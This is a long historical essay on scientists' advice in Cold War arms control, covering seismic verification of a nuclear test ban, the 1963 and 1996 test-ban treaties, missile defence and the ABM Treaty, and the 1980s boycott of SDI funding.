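In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of whether anyone could monitor a halt to testing. Bethe chaired the eleven-member panel, which included the Livermore physicist Harold Brown, Herbert York, and officials from the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. The panel had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier.

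In its report to the National Security Council, the panel called for about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, occasional flights over their territory, and inspection teams that could go immediately to any suspicious site. Even then, about 300 tremors a year as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion would remain unexplained. Inspectors who looked only at those equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would have about 35 to investigate. The panel could not agree on whether halting tests would help or harm the United States militarily. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a more favourable report, with 24 Soviet stations and only small risks to the United States, but the declassified version does not support this.

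The CIA's member, Herbert Scoville, thought far fewer stations would be enough. He reasoned that a monitoring system could miss some tests as long as the Soviets feared that it might catch the next one.

Scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, in what became known as the Conference of Experts. Scoville recalled in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviets tried to make detection look easy while the Western delegates stressed its difficulties. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The Americans calculated that reliably identifying 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. The two sides compromised on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which would identify at least 90 per cent of tremors equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

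That left between 20 and 100 suspicious tremors a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, an inspection team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one and then drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations, to begin on 31 October. He offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date, and both sides hurried to finish their planned tests.

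The conference was an achievement for the scientists who wanted a ban. They had shown that Soviet and Western experts could agree on a control system, and the Soviets had even accepted foreign observers on flights over their territory. Edward Teller complained that nobody had considered deliberate evasion, and wrote that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage".

### New data, and the big hole

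The last American tests before the suspension included several underground explosions, which gave American seismologists much better data than Rainier had. The signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as expected, and the first motion was harder to see. Seismologists working for the Air Force concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", according to papers in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

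Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if a 5-kiloton bomb makes a weaker tremor than expected, many more earthquakes resemble it. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could pass for a 5-kiloton explosion, rather than 20 to 100.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed another panel to improve the monitoring system. In March 1959 it recommended installing 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. The panel expected these changes to identify 98 per cent of tremors equivalent to 1 kiloton. Monitoring was therefore still possible despite the new data, but it would be more expensive and intrusive.

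The panel also had to consider a way to cheat that Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, had recently described. RAND scientists had begun working on it in 1958 at Teller's suggestion. A bomb that explodes in a tight tunnel crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out a strong tremor. In a large enough cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the pressure is too low to crush them. The walls flex and spring back, and much less of the energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb, twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, might then produce a tremor like that of a 1-kiloton bomb.

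Killian's panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 confirmed the principle, though the reduction was less than 300-fold. But the cavity has to be enormous, and its volume has to grow in proportion to the bomb's yield. In 1962 American engineers planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to excavate, even though they did not have to keep the work secret.

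In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian suggested telling the Soviets everything about the "Latter Hole" and proposing joint experiments to see whether it worked. He doubted that any experiment without nuclear explosions would convince people, so the Americans might need more nuclear tests to find out whether a test ban would be safe.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory together at technical talks in Geneva in late 1959, although Bethe wanted a test ban and Latter opposed one. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" Bethe believed the calculation was right and defended it, even though it damaged the policy he supported. The government later gave Latter a prize for his work on decoupling and weapons design, according to the Department of Energy's *Albert L. Latter,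 1964*.

Barth found that the experts divided strictly by country on the other disputed questions. From the same explosions, the Americans derived the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the magnitude of the tremor and Y is the power of the bomb in kilotons. The Soviets left out readings they considered unreliable and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a 1-kiloton bomb the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviets put the number at 3,000.

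### How the demand for detection delayed the ban

Opponents of a ban had insisted on reliable monitoring of every prohibited test before the scientists knew what was feasible. Quarles (1958), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*, told Bethe, whose panel was still working, that the United States should not agree to ban any test that the control system could not satisfactorily monitor. He also passed on the Joint Chiefs' view that a halt to testing would put the country at a distinct disadvantage, because it needed tests to develop lighter warheads and a defence against missiles. That December the Atomic Energy Commission likewise wanted to prohibit "only those tests which are detectable and identifiable".

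The principle sounds reasonable, but it made any new idea for hiding a test a reason to keep testing. Latter could show with just a calculation that cheating might be possible, but engineers needed years to show how difficult it would be. The government also never settled how much detection was enough. At the December 1958 meeting, the acting Secretary of State asked how airtight the system had to be, and a Pentagon official replied that random inspections would protect the country fairly well. Richards and Zavales think technical experts ended up answering the question of how much risk of cheating was acceptable, which was really a political one.

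In early 1960 the two sides came close to an agreement. The Americans proposed to ban all tests except underground explosions too small to cause a tremor of magnitude 4.75. The Soviets accepted this limit but also wanted both sides to refrain from smaller tests while scientists improved detection, and the two sides had not agreed on the number of inspections. That spring, Time reported that just as agreement seemed near, Congress called in the country's leading authorities on detection, who all testified that concealment was fast outstripping detection. Another obstacle arose in May, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed.

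The Americans thought a seismic magnitude of 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It actually corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only about 2.5 at the site the Soviets later used in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmits tremors more efficiently. The agreement that American critics considered too risky would therefore have restricted Soviet tests far more tightly than American ones.

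Romney's estimate was also badly wrong. He had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at approximately zero. They had discovered that an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as those from an explosion with the same size P-wave. The discovery came too late for the negotiations, but the science advisers had done a good deal to make it possible. Killian's panel had recommended raising funding for seismology from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million, and the government did so.

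York concluded that objections about verification had stood in for the real ones. According to Magraw, York thought opponents of a test ban were attached to nuclear weapons and had too much faith in technology. But some of the difficulties with verification were genuine, and the Soviets caused many of them. They regarded inspection as espionage and demanded a veto over it. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

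Teller's side could also point to the Soviet tests of 1961. That August the Soviet Union ended the nearly three-year suspension and began its largest series of tests so far. A panel under Bethe found that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the suspension. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable for tests. But the Soviets ended the suspension openly, citing French tests and the Berlin crisis, so better seismometers would not have prevented it. American intelligence had predicted in 1957 that the Soviets would break off openly if they badly needed to test.

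### The 1963 treaty and the Joint Chiefs' safeguards

Time reported that by the summer of 1962 the Pentagon's own research had made underground tests much easier to identify than anyone had expected, and that Kennedy called 16 senior officials together to reconsider the American terms. The Cuban missile crisis that October made the American and Soviet governments more willing to compromise. In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without insisting on an end to underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text within two weeks of meeting in Moscow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had five short articles and did not mention inspection.

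The Atomic Energy Commission had suggested almost the same ban in December 1958, as a first step that would still allow underground testing. In a memorandum for that month's meeting, PSAC acknowledged that this step would answer public worry about fallout, but warned that it would "probably, in the long run, have little effect on weapon development" unless a further ban followed. In 1963 the advisers therefore won something close to what the weapons agency had been willing to concede five years earlier. Bethe regretted that the treaty was not a complete ban but supported it as a useful first step.

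Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify the treaty and thought he had no chance without the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They asked for four safeguards: an extensive programme of underground tests to improve the arsenal, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets cheated, and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy agreed. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and favoured a ban, later wrote that this support had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, backed the treaty only if underground testing was vigorous. The head of Livermore opposed it. Teller told the senators that ratifying it would give away the country's future safety, but in September they approved it by 80 votes to 19.

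The treaty greatly reduced fallout. The Americans, British and Soviets permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign but eventually stopped too, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty was also the first agreement to limit what the nuclear powers could do with their weapons, and its ratification showed that the Senate would accept such an agreement.

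The 1963 test ban treaty did not reduce the number of American tests. The Energy Department's official list has 300 from 1945 to the end of 1962, 47 in 1963, and 683 from 1964 until the last one in September 1992, not counting 24 held jointly with Britain. The average rose from about 17 a year before 1963 to about 24 a year after it. The earlier average is low partly because the United States had few bombs in the first years and partly because it later suspended testing for a time. It never again tested as often as in 1962, when it held 96 tests, but the laboratories could still develop new warheads. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by all countries in the three decades after the negotiations failed to produce a complete ban, or about one a week.

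The treaty did restrict the weapons designers. It ended explosions at very high altitude, which Quarles had listed in 1958 among the experiments essential to a defence against missiles, and it made very large bombs hard to test. But neither limit stopped the work on smaller, lighter warheads that the Pentagon also wanted.

### Did insiders or outsiders win it?

Linus Pauling, who had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, did more than any other scientist to create the demand for a ban, which the insiders could not have created themselves. In 1957 he started a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and in January 1958 he submitted it to the United Nations with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries. He argued that fallout would cause many deaths from cancer. Teller replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

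Other outsiders measured the fallout. From 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and tested them for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body stores in bone as if it were calcium. The group's first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen during the 1950s. In spring 1962, after the new Soviet and American tests, several scientists warned that radioactive iodine might be reaching dangerous levels in milk. Campaign groups made such findings hard for politicians to ignore. They included the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, and Women Strike for Peace, which brought tens of thousands of women onto the streets in November 1961.

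Pauling's independence exposed him to political pressure. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had helped collect signatures, and he refused. But he could publicly call for an end to all testing without first proving that a cavity in a salt dome could not hide a test. In October 1963 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded him the Peace Prize.

The outsiders' best argument, the danger of fallout, also helps explain why the treaty was limited. It was an argument against testing in the open air, and the laboratories could answer it by testing underground. Livermore had already begun to develop underground testing, partly because worries about fallout were delaying its atmospheric tests. Pauling wanted more than cleaner tests, but many of his supporters lost interest once the fallout stopped. The advisers then had much less public support when they asked for a ban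 on underground tests too.

Insiders were needed for a ban on underground tests because it depended on secret data and a technical argument with other scientists. Bethe and his colleagues gave Eisenhower an alternative to Teller's advice and designed a control system that the Soviets accepted in principle. Insiders also brought the public's worries to the president. Jerome Wiesner recalled explaining to Kennedy that rain washes fallout out of the clouds, and watching the president look out of the window at the rain. If they had all stayed outside, most of the officials who told presidents which tests could be detected would have wanted to keep testing.

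The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met privately since 1957, fall between the two groups. In *Containing science*, Rubinson distinguishes this quiet, informal diplomacy from both Pauling's public campaigning and Bethe's work in government, and says that the scientists rarely acted together. At the 1962 conference in London, three Americans and three Soviets proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", so that foreigners would not have to staff posts on Soviet soil. The Soviet government took up the idea within weeks, but it wanted the boxes to replace inspection. The Americans would not accept that, and the final treaty did not need the boxes.

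On this evidence, the outsiders deserve more credit for ending atmospheric testing, and the insiders for keeping a complete ban on the agenda. Neither group's efforts explain the timing very well. The Americans and British offered almost the same limited ban in August 1962, and the Soviets rejected it because it permitted underground tests. Two months later, the missile crisis changed how the American and Soviet governments weighed a ban.

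### JASON's case for a complete ban

Diplomats tried again to negotiate a complete ban in the late 1970s but failed, and they resumed in earnest in 1994. Congress had already imposed a temporary halt on American testing in 1992, under pressure from campaigners and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The scientists had to judge whether the arsenal would stay reliable if the halt became permanent.

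In the summer of 1995 Sidney Drell led a fourteen-person JASON study for the Energy Department. The group included Freeman Dyson, Richard Garwin, veterans of the weapons laboratories, and Robert LeLevier, who had worked with Latter on the theory that a nuclear test could be hidden in a big hole. Some officials wanted the test ban treaty to permit explosions of up to 500 tons. The group concluded that a few years of such tests would add little to what scientists could learn in other ways. It also found that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep, because the country had tested those designs and understood them well. In August President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

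JASON's confidence depended on stockpile stewardship, a programme in which the laboratories would maintain old warheads without exploding them. Scientists take warheads apart to look for ageing, photograph non-nuclear implosions with powerful X-rays, and check computer simulations against the records of past tests. They also use giant lasers to produce small amounts of fusion. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme. The administration too gave safeguards, which closely resembled the Joint Chiefs' four, except that stewardship replaced underground tests.

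| | 1963 treaty | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it banned | Tests in the air, in space and under water | All nuclear explosions |
| What the laboratories got | A large programme of underground tests | Stockpile stewardship, without tests |
| Senate vote | 80 to 19 in favour | 51 to 48 against, in 1999 |
| American tests since | 683 from 1964 to 1992 | None |

The 1995 bargain undermined its own purpose much less than the 1963 one, which gave the laboratories the tests that Bethe had wanted to stop. In 1995 they received money and machines to replace testing. The Energy Department, which ran the laboratories, paid for the JASON study, so JASON's support for the programme suited its client. But the study's conclusion about small tests went against what the Pentagon wanted, and four retired or serving weapons designers signed it.

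Critics worried that stewardship would preserve the ability to design new bombs. Bethe shared some of that concern, and in 1997 he urged Clinton to stop all work on new types of nuclear weapon, including work done on computers. Later events give the critics some support. A Wall Street Journal report reprinted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026) describes a private fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. Such facilities help to check, without explosive tests, that new designs will have the desired effect. The report adds that the Trump administration has reversed earlier limits on pursuing new warheads.

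The stewardship programme also failed to win Senate support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. During the October 1999 debate, the directors of the weapons laboratories would not guarantee that the programme could replace testing, and opponents again argued that small tests might escape detection. York wrote that the nuclear weapons establishment opposed a complete test ban more than any other arms control measure.

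### The complete ban in 2026

The treaty has 188 signatures but is still not in force, because nine of the countries whose approval it requires have not ratified it. The United States is one of them, and Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia and China are too. With Tonga's ratification, the whole Pacific region has now ratified the treaty, but funding problems threaten the monitoring network, according to the Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the network already works better than its designers expected.

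In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that testing nuclear weapons is the Energy Department's job, not the Pentagon's, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. By October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing. Specialists interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* warned that if it did, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge. In 1958 Bethe's panel had similarly expected the Soviets to improve faster than the Americans if both kept testing.

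The argument about hidden tests has also returned. In 2026 the American government accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but the United States has helped to prevent that by refusing to ratify it. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled blast Latter described in 1959. A week later the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US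 and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

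## Did inside advice restrain the arms race or serve it?

The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout but left the laboratories free to test underground, so both admirers and critics of the science advisers can cite it. Missile defence is a better test of who is right. Between 1958 and 1972 the advisers helped develop defences against ballistic missiles, told presidents that these would not protect the country from a Soviet attack, and campaigned against them in public. The United States and the Soviet Union then signed a treaty that banned nearly all such defences.

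### Wilson's case against the advisers

Benjamin Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, argues that the scientists who set out to control the arms race ended up serving the institutions that ran it. He summarised the argument in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*. The argument has four premises.

Wilson starts with strategic stability, and finds that strategists were talking about protecting retaliatory weapons before they had the theory, not deriving their policies from it as the usual story has it. They later applied the theory "in flexible and sometimes inconsistent ways", often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. In missile defence, for example, the theory implies that defending cities is destabilising, because it weakens the enemy's ability to retaliate, but that defending missile silos is stabilising,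 because it protects one's own. Both defences can use much the same radars and interceptors, so anyone who wanted to keep developing them could find a stabilising purpose. But a theory that arrives after the policy is not necessarily a pretext, since people often do something sensible before they can explain the principle.

Wilson's second premise is that the theorists were not independent, because they represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions whose interests shaped their arguments. Publishers Weekly's favourable review of *Strange Stability* emphasises that the scientists who issued public warnings were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects. The public knew little about these ties.

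Wilson also says that these scientists "always" argued for more research and development to make better weapons, and he calls them "R&D elites". In an essay on the book, *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) highlights Wilson's phrase for their policy, the "doctrine of development without deployment". An adviser who followed it could oppose every weapon the Pentagon wanted to field and still keep the laboratories busy. "Always" is too strong, though. The General Advisory Committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, although the same report asked for more work on atomic weapons, and Hans Bethe urged President Clinton in 1997 to stop all work on new types of nuclear weapon.

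Wilson says that the advisers got disarmament ruled out by arguing that nobody could verify it or erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so the first country to rearm would have a big advantage. If each side has 1,000 bombs, a country that hides ten more gains almost nothing, but if each side is supposed to have none, ten hidden bombs give it a monopoly. Wilson answers that this argument was "very convenient" for the military research organisations the advisers represented. It was convenient, but it may also be correct, and supporters of disarmament still need to say how they would deal with a country that hides bombs.

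Wilson concludes that the advisers protected existing arrangements and prevented more radical change, "sometimes without realizing they were doing it". This differs somewhat from the usual charge of co-optation, because many of them had worked for these institutions before they called for restraint.

Paul Rubinson puts more of the blame on the government, which he says confined sincere critics to technical arguments that other experts could dispute. Wilson describes scientists who got roughly what their institutions wanted, while Rubinson describes scientists who kept losing. The arms race continues in both accounts, so its continuation cannot show which is right.

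### Three accounts of restraint

Other historians think the advisers did restrain the arms race. Zuoyue Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), a history of PSAC, credits the committee with what he calls technological scepticism. While the armed services and their contractors constantly told presidents what new machines would do, PSAC's members pointed out the machines' limits.

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives American experts a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. Adler calls them an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share a theory of how something works and a policy based on it. The two powers had never fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one might start and relied on the experts' models. Adler traces these ideas from American seminars into the government, then to Moscow and into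 the 1972 treaty. According to Matias, a naval officer who reviewed Wilson's book for the U.S. Naval Institute made a similar point less admiringly, arguing that policymakers feel pressed to rely on experts' speculative forecasts when weapons are rarely used.

Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists who met Americans at Pugwash and similar gatherings took home arguments for restraint that their own generals had no reason to make. An ordinary Soviet critic had almost no chance of being heard, but a scientist the leader trusted could change policy quickly because few people could block the change. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), three physicists' first-hand account of disarmament efforts in the 1980s and 1990s, supports this view, though participants have an obvious interest in thinking they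 helped.

Wilson and Adler could agree on nearly every event and still judge the advisers differently, because Wilson measures the outcome against disarmament and Adler measures it against an arms race without limits. A treaty that caps one kind of weapon is disappointing by Wilson's standard but an achievement by Adler's.

### Why decoys are hard to beat

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and its warhead spends most of that time above the atmosphere. With no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path. In Scientific American in 1984, Bethe, Richard Garwin and two colleagues wrote that an attacker could release balloons hiding warheads, balloons with decoys inside, empty balloons, and clouds of fine wire that reflect radar.

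Air drag eventually separates the balloon from the warhead. For objects of the same size, shape and speed, drag slows each one in proportion to the density of the air divided by the object's mass. If the warhead weighs 500 times as much as the balloon, the balloon slows just as sharply in air that is 500 times thinner. Air density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 7 kilometres of height, so the balloon starts to slow about 43 kilometres higher up than the warhead does, and falls behind. A radar can then tell them apart, but by then the warhead is less than a minute from its target.

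The Army developed two interceptors in the 1960s, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan was meant to reach far into space and protect a large region, but it had to be launched before the air had separated the decoys from the warheads. Sprint was fast enough to be launched after that, but it could protect only a small area around its base, so it was better suited to defending missile silos than cities. Silos also need less complete protection, because a country that saves half of its 1,000 missiles can still retaliate with 500, while one that saves half of its 100 largest cities has still lost 50.

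### What the advisers told presidents

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began a large study of missile defence in 1958. A technical history from IDA, the research contractor that later administered JASON, names a PSAC panel among those whose earlier work set the study's direction. ARPA also investigated "penetration aids", meaning decoys and other devices to get American warheads past Soviet defences, which required the same measurements. An engineer who knows how a warhead appears on radar as it enters the atmosphere can use that knowledge to pick it out or to disguise it. This fits Wilson's account well, since the same research served both missile defence and penetration aids, and progress on either gave those working on the other a reason to ask for more.

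Historians disagree about what the advisers recommended next. Wilson argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026 that Bethe and Garwin had served a missile defence system that they criticised in public. Barton Bernstein (2026) checked some of the article's evidence in *Responsibility in scholarship*. In 1960 PSAC wrote of Nike-Zeus, an early interceptor, that "there may be valid arguments", but Wilson left out the "may" when he quoted it. Wilson also wrote that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence that year. Bernstein finds the documents ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.

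A PSAC panel wrote an 18-page report on missile defence in October 1965. Wilson accurately quoted its recommendation for more research and design work but, according to Bernstein, omitted a warning on the third page that deploying a defence might be to "the long-term net disadvantage of the United States". Bernstein suggests that the panel's eleven members disagreed among themselves and gave supporters of missile defence a small part of what they wanted, but he says that confirming this would take more research.

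Bernstein shows that Wilson overstated his case in places, but the panel did recommend development without deployment, as Wilson says. An engineer with no interest in research money might have recommended the same if he thought the defence did not work yet but might one day.

The advisers gave their clearest warning in January 1967, when President Johnson called in his present and former science advisers and heads of Pentagon research. Herbert York recalled in *Race to Oblivion* that everyone present told Johnson not to build a defence of the population against a Soviet attack. That September, Robert McNamara explained in a speech why such a defence made no sense, then announced a thinner one, called Sentinel, against China. George Rathjens and Carl Kaysen, both former government advisers, later wrote that the decision "smacked of election-year domestic politics", since Johnson feared that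 the Republicans would attack him for leaving the country undefended. Wang's technological sceptics probably helped delay a defence and keep it small, but they could not stop a president who wanted one for political reasons.

### The article in Scientific American

In March 1968 Garwin and Bethe explained in Scientific American how an attacker could get past Sentinel with decoys and other tricks. The article took the argument outside the government, where readers who knew some physics could check it.

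According to Matias's summary of Wilson's book, Garwin and Bethe first submitted a draft of the article that supported the system, and the magazine's editors used "assertive hand-holding" to steer them into opposing it. Later activist scientists took the two men as models of independence, unaware that both had contracts with weapons makers.

Wilson acknowledged that it was "hard to say" why Garwin and Bethe had accepted the changes, but wrote that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein objects that nothing Wilson cites shows such a calculation. He also points out that the magazine advertised the article as showing how to "nullify" any defence so far imagined, while Garwin and Bethe wrote only of reducing a defence's effectiveness, which left room for a light system.

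Bethe was open about his willingness to accept a light defence. In Senate subcommittee testimony in March 1969, he called Sentinel's components "well designed" and agreed that Sprint missiles could protect silos, according to Time's *The ABM*. His main complaint was about Spartan. Garwin went further that July, writing to every senator, without an editor's direction, to oppose Nixon's revised system, Safeguard. He told them, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He saw no need to defend the silos at the time, and he urged other scientists and engineers to speak out.

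The evidence about contracts is mixed. Bernstein says there is good reason to think that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for no outside defence contractor after about 1952. Bernstein does not deny that Bethe had such contracts, but asks why Wilson assumes that they shaped Bethe's views. Garwin disclosed his work on missile defence in his letter, but the letter came sixteen months after the article.

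The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Hans Bethe* page shows that three other people replied to Wilson: the physicist Frank von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom, who called Wilson's portrait "false and incoherent". Von Hippel had worked with both Bethe and Garwin. *In Memoriam*, his and Garwin's tribute to Bethe, had described Bethe as "a citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race". Bernstein is more detached, but he was answering Wilson's article and did not address most of the book's argument about disarmament. Nobody else can check the letters from Bethe's papers on which Wilson relies, because the government has since closed the papers to researchers for national security reasons.

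If Wilson is right about the draft, Garwin and Bethe's public opposition began less heroically than their admirers thought. But they kept it up for years, and officials resented it, so it was more than a performance.

### Suburbs, senators and the treaty

Most people who turned against Sentinel did so because the Army had chosen sites near them, on the edges of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, and they did not want nuclear warheads in their suburbs. Time also reported protests by students and faculty on campuses. The arms control experts described in Wilson's 2014 dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders*, joined the residents' protests. They could explain at town meetings what the interceptors would do, and the residents gave members of Congress a reason to listen to the experts.

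In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which moved most of the planned interceptors away from the cities to protect missile silos. This addressed suburban residents' complaint and came close to the use of Sprint that Bethe had accepted. The opposition still grew, although the scientists could have treated the change as a success if they had mainly wanted to keep the technology alive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) lists Bethe and York among the opponents, along with James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig, who between them had been science advisers to three presidents. In August 1969 a motion to stop spending on Safeguard failed in the Senate on a tied vote.

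*Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) also describes how the administration used its advisers' names and misrepresented their confidential advice on missile defence to make it look as if scientists approved, and how Sidney Drell protested. This supports the charge of co-optation even if the advisers gave honest advice, because the public could not read it. Drell could correct the record only by breaking the discretion that officials expected of him.

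In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later cut the limit to one site. The Americans finished theirs in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

In Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel writes that public opposition to nuclear interceptors in the suburbs "resulted in Nixon having to negotiate". That may explain why the Americans were willing to give up a large defence, but it does not explain why the Soviets were. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had told Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and that limiting them made no sense. Adler and Evangelista can explain the change, because Americans had spent years telling Soviet scientists that defences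 would only provoke more missiles. Nixon's supporters said the Senate's approval of Safeguard gave the Soviets something to bargain away. The Soviets may also have feared losing a race against better American electronics, and these explanations are compatible.

Wilson's account explains the treaty's terms better than it explains why the treaty was signed. Both countries could still do research, and could develop and test fixed land-based defences. The treaty prevented large deployments, as the advisers had wanted, and left the laboratories with work to do. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

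### More warheads

While the two governments were negotiating limits on defences, both were working on missiles that could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Americans first tested such a missile in August 1968. Von Hippel explains that fear of Soviet defences drove the deployment, because planners wanted enough warheads to get through even in the worst case. The treaty largely removed that reason, but the deployment continued. Before it began, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each. By 1975 it had replaced 550 of them with missiles carrying three, for a total of 2,100 warheads in the same number of silos.

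By the advisers' own theory, putting several warheads on each missile was a mistake. When each missile carries one warhead and destroying a silo takes two, the attacker runs out of missiles first. But if both sides have 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Striking first then gives an advantage, at least in theory, and both sides know it.

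Rubinson's account fits this case best. York and others publicly opposed the new missiles, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. The Air Force began installing the missiles two months later. But Wilson's criticism of development without deployment also applies. While the missiles were only a research project, an adviser could support the work without approving their use. After the tests succeeded, the Soviets could not rule out that the United States was deploying them, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The best time to stop the weapon was before the tests, and continuing development meant missing that chance.

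### The boycott of Reagan's programme

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics of the programme, officially the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called it Star Wars. Two years later its managers began recruiting university scientists, received about 3,000 inquiries, and publicised them as a sign of academic enthusiasm. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

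The pledge, which the American Physical Society has reprinted, gave both political and technical reasons. It called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and of "dubious scientific validity". It also warned that researchers who took the money would lend SDI their institutions' names just when its managers needed prestigious partners to win over Congress. The signatories wanted to avoid being co-opted, and they thought that even someone who privately disagreed with SDI would help it by taking part. By May 1986, Physics Today reported, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

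Most of these people were outsiders, and no official could punish them for raising moral objections. Yet Bridger found that few of them objected to weapons research as such, and many more thought the system was a bad technical idea. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reports that Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, called the scheme "hare-brained nonsense" and said the public should know scientists did not think it would work. Rubinson could say that scientists had absorbed the government's rule about technical arguments so thoroughly that they followed it unprompted, but they may simply have thought the system would not work.

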